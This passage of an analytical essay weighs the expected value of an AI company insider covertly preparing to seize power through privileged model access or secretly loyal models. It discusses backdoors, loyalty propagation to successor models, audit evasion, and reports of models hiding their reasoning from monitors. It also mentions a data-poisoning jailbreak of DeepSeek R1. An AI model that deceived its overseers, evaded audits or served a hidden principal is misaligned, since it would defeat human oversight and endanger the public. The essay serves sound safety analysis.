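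The main federal offence, seditious conspiracy, also requires "two or more persons". In the 2023 edition of the U.S. Code, it covers conspiring to overthrow the government by force and carries up to 20 years in prison.

An insider who plans only with AI models may not be guilty of conspiracy, because the Code requires an agreement with another person. In the text that UMKC reproduces, "person" includes any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. The definitions do not mention machines, although the word "include" leaves some room for argument. A prosecutor might also cite the Code's "unilateral" approach, which vLex's *§ 29.06 "Plurality" Requirement* contrasts with the common law. Under this approach a court looks at the guilt of the one defendant, so someone can be guilty of conspiring with an undercover officer who only pretends to agree. A chatbot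 that plays along is somewhat like that officer, but the officer is a person, as the Code requires.

Other offences don't require a second person. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who incites, starts, assists or engages in a rebellion or insurrection faces up to ten years in prison. This offence seems to require an actual rebellion, or at least incitement to one, and quiet preparation involves neither.

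German law is stricter. Under the Criminal Code (juris English translation), preparing a "specific high treasonous undertaking" against the Federation is a crime even for someone acting alone. Preparation normally carries one to ten years in prison, and the undertaking itself normally carries life or at least ten years. However, a court may reduce or waive the penalty for a person who voluntarily abandons the plan and does enough to stop others from continuing it.

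These penalties support the assumption that someone caught preparing loses less than someone whose attempt fails. But the word "specific" may exclude somebody who is only keeping a possibility open, since they may have no particular undertaking in mind. High treason in Germany also requires force or the threat of force, and seditious conspiracy in the United States requires force. A takeover that relied on persuasion and hacking might involve neither force nor the threat of it, as courts usually understand those terms.

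### Losses that need no crime

A chief executive can lose almost everything without committing a crime. A board with enough votes can dismiss one and may not need proof of anything. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements or misuse of company resources without mentioning a coup. Governments can cancel contracts, and researchers can leave for a competitor.

The standard of proof falls accordingly. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court generally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The 56% suspicion that followed seven independent weak signals would fall far short in a criminal trial. It might be enough in a civil trial if the conduct gave somebody a valid claim, and most boards would act on much less.

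Political leaders also act on suspicion. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) tested a theory in which a ruler who sees credible signs that supporters are plotting may purge them. They think rulers prevent many contemplated coups, perhaps most, by acting first. To test the theory, they estimated each leader's risk of facing a coup or revolt from the leader's health and experience, the economy and existing institutions. These estimates predicted later institutional changes at least as well as actual coups and revolts did.

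That fits the idea that rulers respond to threats before anybody acts, but the evidence is indirect because the outcome measured was institutional change, not the fate of plotters. The sceptic's case is also complicated by the fact that a ruler who purges on thin evidence will purge some innocent people. Staying loyal therefore isn't safe either, and the position a plotter risks is worth less.

### Foiled plots and failed coups

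The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a University of Illinois dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. About 54% of the 880 attempts succeeded, a much higher rate than the leader's chance of success in the worked example. But people who expect to fail tend not to try, so this rate overstates a typical plotter's chances.

The number of foiled plots is much less certain, because a plot that never got going is easier to overlook than a successful coup. An edition of the Cline Center dataset that ran to 2023 listed 443 successes, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. The newer edition covers only a little more time but has 7% more successes, 16% more failed attempts and 37% more conspiracies. Much of the growth seems to come from better searching. For version 2.2.1, the Cline Center added 67 events, 47 of which its researchers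 found by going through another dataset, Colpus.

Conspiracies make up 24% of the events in the newest edition. An earlier edition described this category as "thwarted conspiracies", according to the Cline Center, so it would not include plots that the plotters abandoned and nobody discovered. The 24% therefore doesn't measure the chance that the authorities catch a plotter early.

In the worked example, the 85.5% of cases in which the option lapses would leave no trace. A historian who saw only the other cases would find early capture in 34% of them, about seven times the true risk. The 24% in the dataset is therefore compatible with a very small chance of capture, or with one of nearly a quarter if few plots lapse unseen. Governments also sometimes invent plots, which pushes the figure the other way.

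Plotters caught early might be punished less severely than those who fail in the act, but a systematic comparison is hard to find. Some models of coups do not allow for a difference. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) assigns every failed attempt a payoff of zero and includes no stage at which a plotter might be caught beforehand.

Most leaders of failed coups survive, according to a September 2025 article by the political scientists Chin and Wright, who have documented the fates of hundreds of coup leaders. The article, republished by Talking Points Memo as *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, cites an estimate that 40% of coup conspirators are punished fairly lightly, often with demotion, dismissal or exile. In democracies, elected leaders who try and fail to seize extra powers are usually impeached and removed from office.

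These cases give little support to the idea that plotters who are caught early reliably face mild consequences. In 1978 the Zairean dictator Mobutu Sese Seko executed more than a dozen junior officers and civilians over an alleged plot that his government had uncovered. Hugo Chávez led a coup attempt in Venezuela in 1992, went to prison for it, and won the presidency in an election six years later. Jerry Rawlings failed to seize power in Ghana in May 1979 but succeeded the next month. Christian Malanga died in a shootout during his coup attempt in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024.

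How severely plotters are punished seems to depend at least as much on who punishes them as on how far they got. In Brazil, military plotters used to receive amnesties under pressure from the armed forces, which historians say encouraged further attempts (The Irish Times, *Bolsonaro verdict marks end to Brazil's notorious leniency with military men*, 2025). But in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced the former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months over a plot to overturn his election defeat. Prosecutors had argued that he incited a riot in the hope that the army would step in, so the case falls between preparation and a full attempt.

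If people are treated leniently because they have power over those who would punish them, an AI developer's leader might benefit too. A government that relied heavily on the company's models could hesitate to prosecute its leader. This is speculative, but such hesitation would reduce the risk of punishment if the leader were caught, just when the means of seizing power had become most dangerous.

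### Soldiers have to recruit

Most of this evidence comes from soldiers and politicians, who need other people's help, and any recruit might inform on them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of informing, independently of the others, a plotter with ten recruits faces a 40% chance of betrayal, and one with twenty faces 64%. At 40%, preparing is a losing plan in the worked example even if the penalty for capture is only 10.

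Recruitment is also among the least deniable steps, because an officer has no innocent reason to ask colleagues to join a coup. Where agreeing to stage a coup is itself a crime, the plotter may be guilty as soon as a recruit says yes.

An insider working mainly with AI could avoid much of the recruiting that exposes military plots, and to that extent the history of those plots overstates the insider's risk of early capture. Colleagues or company records could still expose the insider, because an AI company keeps detailed records of what its staff and systems do, and several people normally work on training a model. An insider who needs engineers to change a model, or to ignore somebody else changing it, faces the same risk as a soldier recruiting for a coup.

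The punishments also differ. An executive in a democracy is unlikely to be executed, but may have a fortune and a reputation to lose, which a junior officer lacks.

### Would discovery ruin a chief executive anyway?

A sceptic could argue that suspicion alone would ruin the insider, even if the evidence were too ambiguous for a court to convict. On this view, nobody would trust an AI company whose leader was suspected of preparing a coup, and the possible harm is so great that the board would have to act before the facts were clear.

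This is partly right. At a suspicion of 2%, a board should dismiss its leader if leaving a plotter in charge would be more than about 50 times as harmful as dismissing an innocent leader. That ratio seems reasonable when the harm is the loss of a democracy. But a board that put the ratio above 99 would have reason to dismiss its leader at the original 1%, before the leader had done anything, and would then have to distrust the next leader just as much. Such a board would do better to restrict or monitor the conduct, for instance through audits, than to keep dismissing people.

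Even if discovery loses the insider 60, as much as a failed attempt, preparing still has an expected value of +3.0 at a 5% chance of being caught. The objection is stronger for leaders with more to lose. If the leader's present position is worth 100 instead of 60, as in the earlier variation, total ruin means losing 100. Preparing then has an expected value of −2.8 at the same 5% chance. It is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 2.2%, so the most successful executives would need to be very confident that nobody would notice.

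But that calculation attributes the whole risk of ruin to the preparation. An executive who would have taken the same step for ordinary business reasons would have risked a false accusation anyway. Taking it with a later seizure in mind adds to the chance of ruin only if the executive leaves some sign of that intention. The added risk of preparing in this way could therefore be close to zero, even if an accusation would be disastrous. This argument does not apply to steps the executive would not otherwise have taken, such as planting a hidden loyalty in a model, because the whole risk of those steps comes from the plan.

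## Keeping privileged access to powerful models

An executive at an AI company hardly needs to justify having good access to its models, since building and running them is the company's business.

Privileged access is the use of a developer's strongest or least restricted models on terms that others do not have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the term to any use of a system before the developer offers it to outsiders. The whole company might have this access, or only selected teams, a few leaders or, in the most restrictive case, the chief executive alone. Companies publish too little for outsiders to know which arrangement is typical.

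The size of the group with access to a powerful model matters a great deal for a power seizure. If everyone at the company can use the model, an insider has an advantage over the public but not over colleagues, who are best placed to notice and resist a plot.

### Kinds of access and the reasons for them

The most common kind of privileged access is using a model before its release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, more than a year before the public could use it. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Developers need this time to find faults and dangers before customers do, and Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine. They also see commercial reasons for delay, since competitors can learn from a released model,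 and if a model can do AI research, its developer may earn more by using it for that than by offering it to customers.

Some insiders can also use models with few safeguards. Released models refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, but developers keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies use these versions for research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful. A team testing how much a model could help a terrorist, for instance, will learn little from a version that refuses to answer. Staff may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with this permission could make an internal system harmful, on purpose or by mistake.

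Exemption from monitoring is harder to justify. Developers usually log what customers do with a model. Davidson and colleagues expect that chief executives could demand unmonitored access for themselves, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal risk. Both concerns are real, since a chief executive may ask a model about lawsuits, dismissals and takeover bids, and an opponent in court could demand the record. But they are better reasons to let very few people read the logs than to keep no logs.

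Authority over computing power is the easiest kind of privileged access to overlook. Someone who can run 10,000 copies of a model can do far more than someone who can run only one. Somebody has to divide a company's chips between customers, experiments and training new models, so some senior employees hold this authority as part of their job. Davidson and colleagues note that senior figures could use it to direct more computing power to their own projects.

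An insider who already has privileged access to powerful models can keep it mostly by doing nothing. This takes almost no money or effort, and there is no new step for anyone to discover.

### Why fewer people may have access

Davidson and colleagues argued in April 2025 that far fewer people would eventually have access to the best AI capabilities. At that time, many employees could use helpful-only models, and the public got restricted versions some months later.

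Access to AI models may narrow as the models become more dangerous. A company whose models can design weapons or break into secure systems has good reason to keep them from the public and from most of its staff. But the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who has the authority to insist on an exemption that employees would find hard to prevent. If 5,000 people lose access to a model and five keep it, those five become much more powerful relative to everyone else, even though their own access hasn't changed.

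Automating AI research would have a similar effect. Researchers need strong models to do their work, but a company may no longer need the researchers once AI can do that work. Its leaders could then direct a huge AI workforce with few human witnesses.

Davidson and colleagues also expected fewer companies to stay at the frontier, because training costs are rising and governments might merge projects for security. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. If progress became ten times as fast, a company that held back a model for six months would be ahead of the public by five years of progress at today's pace.

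Access matters here only relative to what other people have. Davidson and colleagues say that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because the others could keep it in check.

### Unreleased models in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, cited more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones at all. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, a summary of the Axios article, described a compromise in which outsiders would get business,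 scientific and mathematical applications instead of the models' full capabilities.

The public has seen some of what these models can do. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

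The companies held these models back for safety, which is no evidence that anyone intends to seize power. A company with no plotters would also hold back a model it could not control, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The employees who spoke to Mills had a different fear, that executives would put profit before safety. An executive who wanted exclusive access would instead have a reason to oppose release.

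The article supports what Davidson and colleagues say about the public's access, but not yet what they say about employees' access. Mills did not report that use of the models had narrowed to a few leaders. Wider use seems more likely, since so many people knew about the models and at least one mathematician on the staff could use one. The companies also have not finished automating their researchers' jobs. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

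Models that anyone can download are also not very far behind those on sale. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. If that gap is measured from release, and a developer first keeps its model internal for six months as OpenAI did with GPT-4, outsiders can download something equivalent about ten months after insiders start to use it. An insider who took a copy of today's best model would therefore lose most of the advantage within a year, so it is more valuable to keep a position that gives early access to each new model.

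Outsiders cannot easily tell how large the advantage is at any moment. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, or how staff use them. Much of what the public knows about the models of 2026 comes from employees who talked to a journalist.

### An option that nobody prepared

If companies restrict access to powerful models for good reasons but exempt their own leaders, those leaders will gain part of the option to seize power without doing anything to get it.

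The worked example assumed that a leader who had not prepared would have only a 2% chance of success, even under good conditions. Suppose instead that the access that comes with the job raises this to 50%. An attempt under good conditions is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. Good conditions have a 10% chance, so waiting to see whether they arise is worth 2.0, uses no resources and carries no risk of capture. Covert preparation, which raises the chance of success to 80%, is still worth 5.5 in total, but the leader already has 2.0 without it, so preparation adds only about 3.5.

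| Chance of success under good conditions without preparing | Value of waiting without preparing | What covert preparation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 37.5% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 5.2 | 0.3 |

If ordinary access gives the leader no more than the break-even chance of 37.5%, it has no option value by itself. Above that, the better ordinary access gets, the less covert preparation can add. The leader also has more to lose by getting caught, because capture would now destroy an option that existed without any preparation. In the 50% case, preparing is better than waiting only if the chance of capture is below about 26%, instead of 37.5%. If capture is as bad for the leader as a failed attempt, the limit falls from about 9% to about 6%.

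A weaker case for covert preparation does little to reduce the danger to everyone else. In the 50% case, a leader who never prepares still seizes power 5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for one who prepares. About two-thirds of the danger would therefore exist without any preparatory step that a colleague could report or a prosecutor could charge.

Davidson and colleagues seem to mean such people when they write of opportunists. They suggest that stopping people from "passively ending up with easy access" to dangerous capabilities might prevent most coup attempts. That depends on what share of would-be usurpers are opportunists, which nobody knows. Going by the arithmetic, though, guarding only against deliberate plotters would probably miss many of them.

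In practice, there is no sharp line between having an option and preparing one. An executive might argue against a plan to log senior staff's use of models, or ask to stay on an access list after moving to a job that doesn't require it. Many executives would do these things out of impatience or vanity, and one who also faintly thought they might be useful one day might not know which motive was the real one.

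### A fictional chief executive

In October 2025, Alex Kastner wrote a story about such a person, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The company and its chief executive are fictional.

The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside once it understands what his models can do. He has exclusive access to a helpful-only model that keeps no record of his conversations. Over about a month, he gathers administrative permissions in case he later decides to make the company's models secretly loyal to him. When he does so, he still puts off deciding whether and how to use that loyalty.

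The permissions therefore give him the option to create the loyalties later, and the loyalties give him the option to take power later still. He never has to decide to become a dictator. He also never stakes everything on an open attempt, because he ends up as the power behind an elected president. The sceptic's formula assumes a single gamble with a large loss L, so it doesn't fit any point in the story.

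A story can show only that such conduct would make sense, not that anyone would engage in it. Kastner also makes several assumptions that favour the plotter: that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that nobody can check with confidence which goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner acknowledges that the first two are in tension and that the first may well be false.

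The AI Futures Project team also guessed the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world. Their guesses ranged from 2% to 20%, and they would guess higher if a small group seizing power together also counted.

These guesses are conditional on AI systems not taking over themselves. Someone who says 20%, but also thinks there is an even chance of an AI takeover, puts the overall probability at 10%. The range reflects disagreement between members of the team, who give no calculation for it.

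These figures also can't be used for p in the worked example, because they cover the chief executives of all AI companies and combine the chance that one of them tries with the chance that the attempt works. An answer of 2% could mean a 10% chance that somebody tries and a 20% chance of success, or the reverse. The insider's calculation would be very different in those two cases, though even a 20% chance of success is below the break-even point in the example.

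### How far access is from control of a state

The government can still arrest a chief executive who has a brilliant model, and it can order the electricity to a data centre cut off. Even using the model to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not make soldiers follow the executive's orders.

Politicians also noticed the models quickly. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar urged fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of 20-year prison sentences for anyone caught developing superintelligence. Politicians can make statements and proposals without following through, so this is only slight evidence that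 the state would act in time. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models have already put their owners beyond the law.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which exclusive access could lead to power, but each needs something more. Hacking an army's autonomous weapons is possible only if the army has come to depend on them. Building a secret force takes factories and robots. Superior political strategy would probably help a president more than a company executive, because a president already has an office whose powers can grow. They also say it is unclear how far AI will surpass humans at strategy and persuasion.

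The sceptic is therefore right that access alone would not have been enough in 2026, and it may never be enough. But access could still be worth keeping if it can be combined with other preparation. Suppose that access alone gives a 20% chance of success under good conditions, and that covert preparation without access gives 30%. Both are below the break-even point of 37.5%, so neither has any value by itself. If the two together give 80%, the combination is worth 5.5. An insider who might later prepare in other ways therefore has a reason to keep access, even if access alone would never be enough.

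For this to work, the models must do what the insider wants. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or gave a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. An insider planning a coup would therefore depend on an AI that its own makers could not fully control. If there were an even chance that the AI would fail or act against the insider at the decisive moment, the 80% chance would fall to 40%, and the value of preparing would fall from +5.5 to −0.6. Kastner also points out that an AI serving the chief executive looks much the same from outside as one that is using him. These risks should seriously deter a careful insider.

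Privileged access is also easy to take away. In Kastner's story, the government sets up an oversight committee and the chief executive loses his special access to the models. He keeps the option of seizing power only because the models are already secretly loyal to him.

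## Hidden loyalties in models

A loyalty built into a model could remain after the insider leaves the job. But it would be much harder to explain away than privileged access, because no company would want a model that secretly serves one of its executives.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be an AI company executive or a hostile government, for example.

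Hidden loyalty differs from open loyalty in that it is not disclosed. As an example of open loyalty, Davidson and colleagues imagine an AI system that replaces a company's senior engineers and follows any lawful instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. Everybody can see whom the system obeys, so customers and governments can at least object. The system is still dangerous, because a chief executive could order it to build a hidden loyalty into its successors.

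A backdoor is a response to a particular trigger, such as a password, that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a general goal and the model works out how to serve it. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might add a security flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. A model with a secret loyalty might write clean code, even though a flaw would help its principal, because it judges that reviewers would probably catch the flaw.

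There is no sharp line between the two. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on two scales based on how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. Both scales run from a model that does one fixed thing for its principal on one fixed cue to a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses its own methods.

The agenda also requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. On that account, Grok 4 favoured Musk's opinions although nobody had planted a loyalty. Models may also pick up goals in training that are unrelated to any person.

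### How a loyalty could work as an option

A secretly loyal model can do ordinary work for as long as its principal likes. Every copy carries the loyalty, so a few compromised systems could produce an entire workforce of secretly loyal AIs, as Davidson and colleagues point out. If armies came to depend on such systems, the principal could order a coup at any time, or never. Keeping a human agent in place for years is harder, since people want money, lose interest and sometimes confess.

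Developers replace their models often, however, so a secret loyalty would be a short-lived option unless it passed to new models. Davidson and colleagues argue that once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, each loyal generation could make the next one loyal, until a descendant is deployed in a government or an army. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes this transfer as almost always necessary, because the model in use when the stakes are highest will probably not be the one first compromised.

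The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that attackers will wait until AI can do AI research, because before then the work is probably too difficult for one person and the loyalty has no reliable way into later models. Davidson and colleagues likewise thought in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing. Until AI can do the work, the easiest course for an insider is to keep a position from which they could plant a loyalty later.

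The option comparison fits some loyalties better than others. If a model does nothing until its principal gives a signal, the principal decides whether and when to act, as the holder of an option does. The loyalties that could achieve the most leave that decision to the model's own judgement, which gives the principal the least control over timing. The model might begin to sabotage a rival when conditions are bad, and its principal could then face the consequences of an attempt that nobody ordered.

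### Evidence the insider cannot take back

Planting a loyalty in a model requires changing something, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, describe several places where traces of the change could remain. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record how well each performs, so crude changes to the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, stand out when somebody compares the copies. Altered training data may leave no obvious mark on the finished model, but the data is evidence if the company has kept it. Companies don't keep everything, and Banerjee and Aarne say that a full record of every training step would probably take up too much storage.

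An insider who has an AI system do the work must instruct it, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that the instructions have to be specific and in something close to ordinary language, so anyone who reads the chat logs could understand them. Passing the loyalty on to the next model creates further evidence, because the current model has to interfere with how the company develops it.

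Such evidence would be far more damaging than a record of who used a model. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 executives are plotters. Suppose that a fifth of the plotters have a company model that favours them, and that 2% of the innocent executives do too, through accidents like the one xAI described. Finding such a model should raise the probability that its beneficiary is a plotter from 1% to about 9%. If investigators also find that somebody secretly altered the training data to produce the favouritism, and this is true of a fifth of the plotters but only one in 10,000 of the innocents, the probability should rise to about 95%.

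Safety researchers deliberately build disloyal models to practise detecting them. But they usually have colleagues who know about the experiment and a plan to publish it, and a plotter could not easily produce either.

The evidence also remains after the insider gives up, which undermines the assumption that letting the option lapse has almost no downside. An insider who abandons a loyal model must either remove the loyalty, which is another suspicious act, or hope that nobody examines the old copies, while someone who stops using privileged access may leave nothing incriminating behind. If being caught is as bad for the leader as a failed attempt, a further 5% chance that someone discovers the loyalty after the option has lapsed lowers the value of preparing in the worked example from +3.0 to +0.4.

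The legal penalty is less certain than the loss of reputation. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether American computer-fraud law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

### A loyalty its principal cannot check

Developers keep training their models after any tampering and keep updating them after release. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this later training could erase a loyalty unless the model resists being changed. But a model that resists change may also resist its principal, who might want to alter its instructions or call off the plan.

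In an older experiment, published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. However, the backdoors had fixed triggers and did not require the models to understand a principal's interests. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a simple hidden behaviour can survive later training, but much weaker evidence that a complicated loyalty would.

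A loyalty may also turn out broader than its principal wanted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an experiment in which models trained on insecure code became broadly malicious, even saying that AIs should enslave humans. Someone who tried to make a model favour one dictator could similarly end up with one that praises dictators everywhere, which users would soon notice. The essay argues that this probably won't be much of an obstacle, because the loyalties researchers have trained so far have mostly stayed within their intended bounds. But those loyalties were simple, and nobody knows whether the loyalty of a model with wide discretion would stay within bounds too.

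If the model waits for a signal, anyone who learns the signal may be able to use it. A rival inside the company could gain the same option without preparing it, and an investigator could pose as the principal and watch what the model does. A model that recognised its principal in a subtler way would be harder to fool, but it could fail to recognise the real principal.

The worst case for the principal is a model that only appears loyal. Davidson and colleagues warn that people might stage a coup with AI systems without knowing that the systems have their own goals. The coup might succeed until the systems seized power for themselves. A secretly loyal model has to mislead auditors, colleagues and perhaps governments, and one that can do this can probably mislead its principal too.

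The principal would want to test the model's loyalty before relying on it. But if a test reliably shows whether a model is loyal to a particular person, auditors may find and use it too. If no such test exists, the principal is trusting a system that is good at hiding its aims, and will learn whether it obeys only when failure would be most damaging. The principal would therefore want a loyalty that only they could verify, which may not be possible.

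In the worked example, preparing is worthwhile only if r, the chance that the loyalty works as intended, is above about 55%, so an even chance that the AI fails or turns on the insider makes preparing a losing plan. This assumes that betrayal by the AI is no worse for the leader than an ordinary failure. If the leader loses 200 from betrayal instead of 60, r must be above about 79%.

A leader with extreme ambitions would accept much worse odds. If V is 1,000 and the loss from betrayal is 60, r only has to exceed about 8%. Fear of a disobedient model should therefore deter a fanatic much less than a leader who has a good life to lose.

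### How often auditors find hidden aims

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams that did not know the aim to investigate the model. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

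Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the difference in access suggests that an executive who decides what auditors may see could greatly influence what they find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about the behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

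The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and one meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%. Success also depended on the type of behaviour. By conversation alone, the investigator discovered a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

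How the researchers trained the models mattered even more. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models that were easiest to audit, but gave little or no advantage on the hardest. The overall rates cover all 14 behaviours, so none is specific to secret loyalties. A success may also be less useful than it sounds, because an auditor who makes ten guesses without an answer sheet wouldn't know which one was right.

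Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits mostly missed narrow loyalties, while checks of the training data found traces of them.

Experts disagree about whether behavioural audits alone would catch a secret loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) judged that they probably could at the time, though this might change as models got better at keeping secrets. Banerjee and Aarne thought behavioural tests were unlikely to reveal even basic backdoors, and trusted examining a model's internal workings more. The results for narrow loyalties support Banerjee and Aarne's view. A broad loyalty might be easier to notice because it would affect the model's behaviour more often, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether anyone can build one with current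 methods.

*AI Integrity* similarly distinguishes what is feasible from what is speculative. Basic backdoors are feasible, and at least one has been found outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne thought that sophisticated loyalties, in which a model schemes for its principal without a trigger, were beyond the models they knew, which lacked the necessary intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation. But they expected that models might acquire these abilities in the near future.

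That judgement could soon be out of date, because Mills's sources described unreleased models that already hid their reasoning at times. But hiding reasoning still falls far short of pursuing one person's interests over many months.

### Why these experiments give no value for q

A laboratory detection rate is the chance that an auditor finds a hidden behaviour, given that there is an audit and something to find. To estimate q, the chance of capture while preparing, from this rate, we would also need to know how likely a company is to run a serious audit, what its auditors could examine, and whether they could connect a suspicious model to the person responsible.

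The answers matter because q must stay below about 9% if the leader would lose 60 if discovered. If an audit would find the loyalty and identify the culprit one time in three, the chance of an audit would have to be below about 28%, even with no other way to get caught. This suggests that an insider who expects regular, independent audits has good reason not to plant a loyalty, even if each audit usually fails. The deterrent is much weaker for an insider who expects no audit or can control it.

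Laboratory results could make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the tested models were not made by an insider who knew the company's audit methods and could keep trying until a model passed. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so the people best placed to plant a hidden loyalty may also be well placed to block an investigation.

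But the experiments could also make detection look harder than it is. They usually leave out colleagues who might talk, instructions in chat logs and unexplained use of computing power. An investigator at a real company could also start with a list of suspects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals to test for, plus up to about 2,000 more if every technical insider counts. A loyalty also tends to point to its beneficiary, although an enemy could plant one to frame somebody.

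It is also unclear whether laboratory models with implanted secrets are hiding beliefs at all. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, notes that they may only have learnt to give certain outputs in response to certain inputs. A detection tool that works on such a model might fail on one that reasons about what to conceal, or it might work better, because that reasoning could leave detectable traces of its own.

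All this makes q for a planted loyalty uncertain, but probably higher than for privileged access, which an executive has anyway. This q also depends heavily on things the company controls, especially its records and what it lets outsiders examine.

### Whether a loyal model would change the odds enough

A hidden loyalty might not help much even if nobody discovered it. In Kastner's story, the secretly loyal models gradually improve the chief executive's public standing and quietly undermine his rivals. A reader commented that such subtle manipulation probably couldn't increase a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold, and that success would remain unlikely because those odds were already very small. Stronger manipulation would be more effective, but the people losing power would notice that something was wrong.

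This objection would be decisive in the worked example. Preparation raises the chance of success under good conditions from 2% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 196. If it multiplied them by only ten, the chance would rise to about 17%, well below the 37.5% needed to break even. The leader would never make the attempt, so planting the loyalty would take effort and add risk for no benefit.

The result is different for a leader who already has a 10% chance under good conditions, perhaps because of privileged access. Multiplying those odds by ten gives a chance of about 53%. Preparing is then worth +1.3 if getting caught means a loss of 10, but −1.2 if it means a loss of 60, which is closer to what the leader might lose if a planted loyalty were discovered. The reader worried instead that such a leader's 10% chance of dictatorship without any secret loyalty would be alarming enough by itself,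 and that the loyalty would distract from it.

The reader offered the factor of ten as a low-confidence guess, and had at first underestimated the AI in the story. After learning that it was far better than any human at politics, the reader put the chance that such manipulation would work above 50%. Kastner replied that the AI might not need to be that good. He thought a system as skilled as the best human politicians would already have a good chance if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. Another commenter, however, saw no evidence that an AI able to nudge large groups of people could also get particular individuals to do particular things.

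The dispute is about persuasion, which is only one way to seize power. A hidden loyalty in widely deployed autonomous weapons could change the odds far more, because the principal would control armed force directly and would not need to persuade anyone. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to vet such weapons carefully, but warn that vetting may come too late if the AI systems that helped develop the weapons were already loyal to someone.

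## How long the option can be held, and what ends it

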